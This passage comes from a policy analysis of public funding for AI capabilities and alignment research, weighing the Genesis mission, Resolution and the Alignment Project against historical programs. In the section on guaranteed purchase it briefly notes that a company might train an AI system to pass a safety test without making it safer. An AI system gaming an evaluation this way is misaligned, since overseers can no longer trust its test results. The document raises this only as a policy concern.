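The simple model of waiting times gives a rough estimate of how much a capabilities program might speed up AI. Suppose companies would take five years on average to reach an AI milestone, and the yearly chance of reaching it rises in proportion to spending. If private spending stays at $286 billion a year, a program that adds $5 billion a year saves about one month, and one that adds $220 billion a year saves a little over two years.

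These estimates are generous because they assume that all the money buys additional research. Part of it would instead raise researchers' pay, as Goolsbee found, and chip prices. If half of the $220 billion went to higher pay and prices, the program would save about 17 months, and less if companies cut back on their own work.

A government could instead merge the leading companies' projects, as some versions of a Manhattan Project for AI would. The merged teams would no longer have to duplicate one another's experiments or hide their results. But the country would no longer have several independent teams in case one failed, and the reorganization would take time. Earlier programs don't show whether the gains would outweigh the losses, because none took over an industry that was already making rapid progress.

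Foreign governments might also respond with programs of their own, as they did to Japan's Fifth Generation project. An American crash program in AI could make the world's most capable systems arrive sooner mainly by frightening other countries into spending more. That would be a drawback for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast to be safe.

#### Direction

Public programs have steered technologies most successfully before a large commercial market existed. The Navy chose its reactor design long before utilities were buying reactors, while semiconductor manufacturers lost interest in the government's special requirements once the government had become a minor customer. AI companies have already built their staff, software and data centers around current methods, so lock-in would now make it harder for a government to move them to a different design.

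Governments have more room to steer the uses of AI that companies neglect. This is the best argument for Genesis, since Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory implies that the users of a general-purpose technology innovate too little. For example, a scientist who organizes years of fusion data so that an AI model can learn from it helps every later fusion researcher, but may get few papers out of the work.

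The government has successfully built scientific datasets before. Brookhaven National Laboratory, which the Energy Department funds, started the public collection of protein structures that Google DeepMind later used to train AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. IFP recommends that Genesis focus on such datasets, classified research and problems like the electrical grid, because companies already lead in scientific AI models and increasingly in automated laboratories.

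A government's needs can also steer companies in a less welcome direction, as police contracts did with Chinese facial recognition companies. Several Genesis challenges concern nuclear weapons, and the Defense Department is one of the mission's largest contributors. If past experience is a guide, companies that get exclusive access to military data may develop more military products.

#### Credit

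Genesis could easily get credit for things that would have happened anyway. For example, one of the October awards pays for a computer simulation of SPARC, a fusion device that Commonwealth Fusion Systems was already building. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have signed agreements with Genesis, and researchers will use commercial models in their projects. If a researcher makes a discovery, it will be hard to tell whether they needed Genesis or only the model.

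Nvidia developed graphics processors for video games, and the neural network that won the 2012 image contest ran on two ordinary gaming cards. These facts count against IFP's claim that the Energy Department launched the revolution in computing that underlies AI when it adopted the chips for its supercomputers, though the department was an important early customer.

A public program could still be useful without speeding up or redirecting AI if it limited what private owners can charge, as the Human Genome Project did. A public AI laboratory that stayed a year behind the leading companies might limit prices in the same way. However, companies that let anyone download their models already provide much of the competition that such a laboratory would offer. AI models also go out of date, unlike a genome, so the laboratory would have to keep paying for new ones.

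### What an alignment program could change

The usual argument for an alignment program is that public money has more effect in a small field. Suppose 100 people are working on a problem in alignment and 10,000 on a problem in capabilities, and each group would need ten years on average. Adding 30 equally good researchers would shorten the expected wait by 2.3 years for the alignment problem and by 11 days for the capabilities problem.

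Economic theory gives a second reason. A method that makes AI systems reliably safe would benefit every developer and the public, so the company that discovered it would capture only a small part of its value. Nelson and Arrow described this problem, but it is worse here because many of the people a badly aligned system might harm are not the developer's customers. Companies therefore have too little incentive to look for such methods and some incentive to keep secret any they find.

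Both reasons are sound, but neither shows that a program would find 30 additional researchers.

#### Scarce researchers

Resolution acknowledges that few experienced alignment researchers are available to lead new groups, and that its own hiring may worsen the shortage. It doesn't currently plan to train early-career people who need close supervision. If all its staff came from other alignment groups and worked at the same rate as before, the grant would save no time. It might still help if the researchers get more done together, with better engineers and more computing, as Resolution expects.

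Researchers' moves from AISI to Resolution also show that a state program has to compete for staff with philanthropy as well as industry. Resolution pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but says it won't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. If 60 people spent $160 million over three years, the cost would be about $890,000 per person per year, including computing. The Alignment Project's average grant was £450,000 for a whole project.

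A program can avoid taking people from the field by recruiting outsiders, but that is expensive too. Myers estimates that moving a biomedical scientist even a modest distance from their usual work takes about $1 million a year in extra funding. At that price, the Alignment Project's first round of funding could have moved about 36 scientists for one year.

The Alignment Project seems to have kept down the cost of redirecting scientists by funding people whose existing tools might apply to alignment. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for example, are testing whether a training method that Silverstein helped develop makes the behavior of AI models more predictable. Such a project requires only a small change of topic, but the smaller the change, the more likely the scientists would have done similar work without the funding.

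#### What companies would do anyway

Companies have their own reasons to do some alignment research. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from an AI model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Irving helped develop the technique at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he and the other founders of Resolution call it today's primary alignment technique.

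Reinforcement learning from human feedback also made AI much easier to sell. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A company would probably have developed the technique for commercial reasons alone. If a government had paid for it, the main effects might have been that the government got the credit and better commercial products arrived a little sooner.

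The boundary between alignment and capabilities therefore matters to a funder. Research that makes models follow instructions tends to pay for itself and may also speed up the spread of AI. The case for public money is stronger for work that companies can't sell, such as finding out whether an alignment method will still work on systems much more capable than today's. Proof that a popular method will fail could be extremely valuable to the public, even if the company using it would rather not see that result.

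This resembles the finishing stage of the Human Genome Project, which Celera skipped because its customers could manage without it. Resolution believes that safety research inside the leading companies has converged on too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental. Resolution has an interest in saying so, since that convergence is its main reason for existing. But the claim fits Bryan and Lemus's model, in which competing firms race toward problems they can solve quickly.

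OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project suggests that public programs can crowd in private money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organization can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support ideas from outside the leading laboratories. But the sum is tiny for OpenAI, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would otherwise have spent the money on similar research, so the contribution can also support the opposite view.

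#### Whether anyone would use the results

An alignment program steers AI only if developers adopt what it finds. Resolution notes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models. The wartime research office also had to get its new weapons adopted, and did so by finding manufacturers and sending scientists to the front. An alignment program might similarly have to pay engineers to make a method work on a large commercial model, and lend those engineers to companies that want to use it.

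The claim about leverage is about half right. Because the field is small, a modest sum can pay for a large share of the work, and a program could affect which topics people study for years. But there are also few people to hire, so the program's effect on speed depends on how many able people it adds from outside the field. Its effect on direction depends on whether it funds work that companies would not do for their own benefit.

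### Whether the results would come in time

Forecasts of when AI will match human experts in most fields range from about two years from now to after 2045. Resolution thinks superintelligence, AI far better than any human expert, could arrive within a few years.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found that public research budgets raised national productivity only after 8 to 15 years. If the same delay applied to a program that began in 2027, its effects would appear between 2035 and 2042, in time for the later forecasts but much too late for the earlier ones.

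For alignment, this comparison is too pessimistic. National productivity rises only after many companies have adopted an invention, while an alignment method might need adoption by only a handful. Some past programs also moved much faster, including the wartime work on radar and penicillin. But the basic discoveries behind both had already been made, whereas alignment researchers don't yet know which of their methods, if any, will work on much more capable systems.

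AI could shorten the research, and Resolution is betting that it will, because AI systems can now run experiments and prove difficult theorems. Its founders think theory is especially suitable for automation, since a proof lets researchers check whether the AI has made real progress. They also warn that AI makes mistakes, that errors of judgment are hard to catch, and that automation may not work in time.

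Faster research would shorten only part of the delay before a program has its full effect. Suppose that delay is twelve years, with three years each for approving the money, training people, doing the research and getting developers to adopt the results. If AI tripled the speed of the research, the total would fall only to ten years. To save much more, the government would also have to approve grants faster, as Coefficient Giving did, and rely less on training new people.

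AI also speeds up the work of companies building more capable systems. If it makes capabilities research and alignment research both three times as fast, alignment doesn't gain on capabilities. A government program could even fall further behind, because its budget process would take as long as before. Alignment gains only if AI helps it more than it helps capabilities, or if someone pays for alignment researchers to use much more AI than they can now afford.

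That last possibility is a fairly good argument for public money. Past programs ran short of scientists because training one takes years, but a funder can buy more computing almost immediately. If AI systems can do a large part of alignment research, a sudden increase in funding should be less likely to go to higher salaries than it was in Goolsbee's data. There would still be a shortage of researchers, because the experienced people who decide what the AI should work on would be even more valuable.

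Because the forecasts differ so much, planning for only one of them would be a mistake. Computing for existing groups could help within months, grants to people in neighboring fields within a few years, and new doctoral programs only after most of a decade. A government that expects AI to match human experts within about two years should spend nearly everything on existing groups, while one that is unsure should fund all three.

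### Which program designs fit

#### Open calls

The Air Force's open competitions succeeded, which is a reason to let researchers propose their own approaches. The Alignment Project did this, and the first Genesis call was fairly broad, with 21 priority areas. But the firms in the Air Force competitions mostly adapted technology they already had, so the result may not carry over to alignment problems that nobody knows how to solve.

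Who selects the research also matters. Kovac reports that a rule proposed by the White House budget office would let political appointees rather than peer reviewers decide which research proposals get federal money. Neural networks recovered after falling out of favor in the United States partly because researchers elsewhere had other funders. Alignment now has several funders, including governments, charities and companies, and a large state program would do more harm than good if it replaced their different judgments with a single set of opinions.

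Another advantage of open calls is that economists can evaluate them. The Energy Department has thousands of unsuccessful Genesis applicants, so if it keeps the reviewers' scores, it could compare projects that narrowly won funding with ones that narrowly lost. The Alignment Project turned down only 41 shortlisted proposals, too few for a precise comparison. If 30 percent of those teams succeeded without its funding, about half of the winners would have to succeed for the difference to be clearly more than chance.

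#### A central laboratory

Radar research worked well in a single building because every part had to fit with the others. Training a very large AI model is similar, but company laboratories already do it. The case for bringing alignment researchers together depends on how much those taking different approaches can learn from one another. Resolution points out that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in a few years, they will get very few chances to build on each other's work.

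A central laboratory risks committing itself to the wrong idea, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did when it fixed its plan for ten years. Resolution hopes to avoid this by giving several research directors control over their own topics and staff. A state laboratory could do the same, but it would need a way to end projects that weren't working, which is harder when each has a political sponsor. IFP expects political resistance even to narrowing down the Genesis challenges, since members of Congress will defend the laboratories in their own states.

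#### Guaranteed purchase

Military orders for integrated circuits helped because private customers were still waiting for a lower price. AI companies already have plenty of customers, so a government promise to buy more capable AI would speed up its development very little.

Guaranteed purchase might be more useful for alignment, because few customers now pay extra for strong evidence that a system is safe. A government could promise to buy only AI systems that meet a demanding standard, or to pay a large sum for a method that meets one, without choosing the method in advance. The Air Force could test whether a circuit worked, but there is no agreed test for whether a highly capable AI system will behave well in situations its developers can't reproduce. A company might also train its system to pass a test without making it safer. Until a good test exists, guaranteed purchases suit narrower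 goals, such as resistance to hacking.

#### Shared computing and data

Shared resources have one of the better records, as DARPA's chip-manufacturing service and speech tests and the Human Genome Project's open data all showed.

Alignment researchers outside AI companies need access to the most advanced models as well as to chips. Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests that a CERN for AI could negotiate such access and let researchers compare the safety of different companies' models. This seems a better use of a public laboratory than trying to build a rival model, because it would cost far less and companies have little reason to arrange the comparisons themselves.

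#### Secrecy

A secret capabilities program would probably slow the spread of its results, as the wartime patent secrecy orders did, although its sponsors might want that if the results were dangerous.

Secrecy would defeat much of the purpose of an alignment program, because a safety method helps only the developers who know about it. Some secrecy may be unavoidable, since companies are unlikely to give outsiders their most advanced models without strict security. Resolution plans to publish its research by default, after checking it for potential misuse. A state program could follow the same rule, keeping the models secure but publishing its methods and test results, even when the results embarrass the companies that supplied the models.
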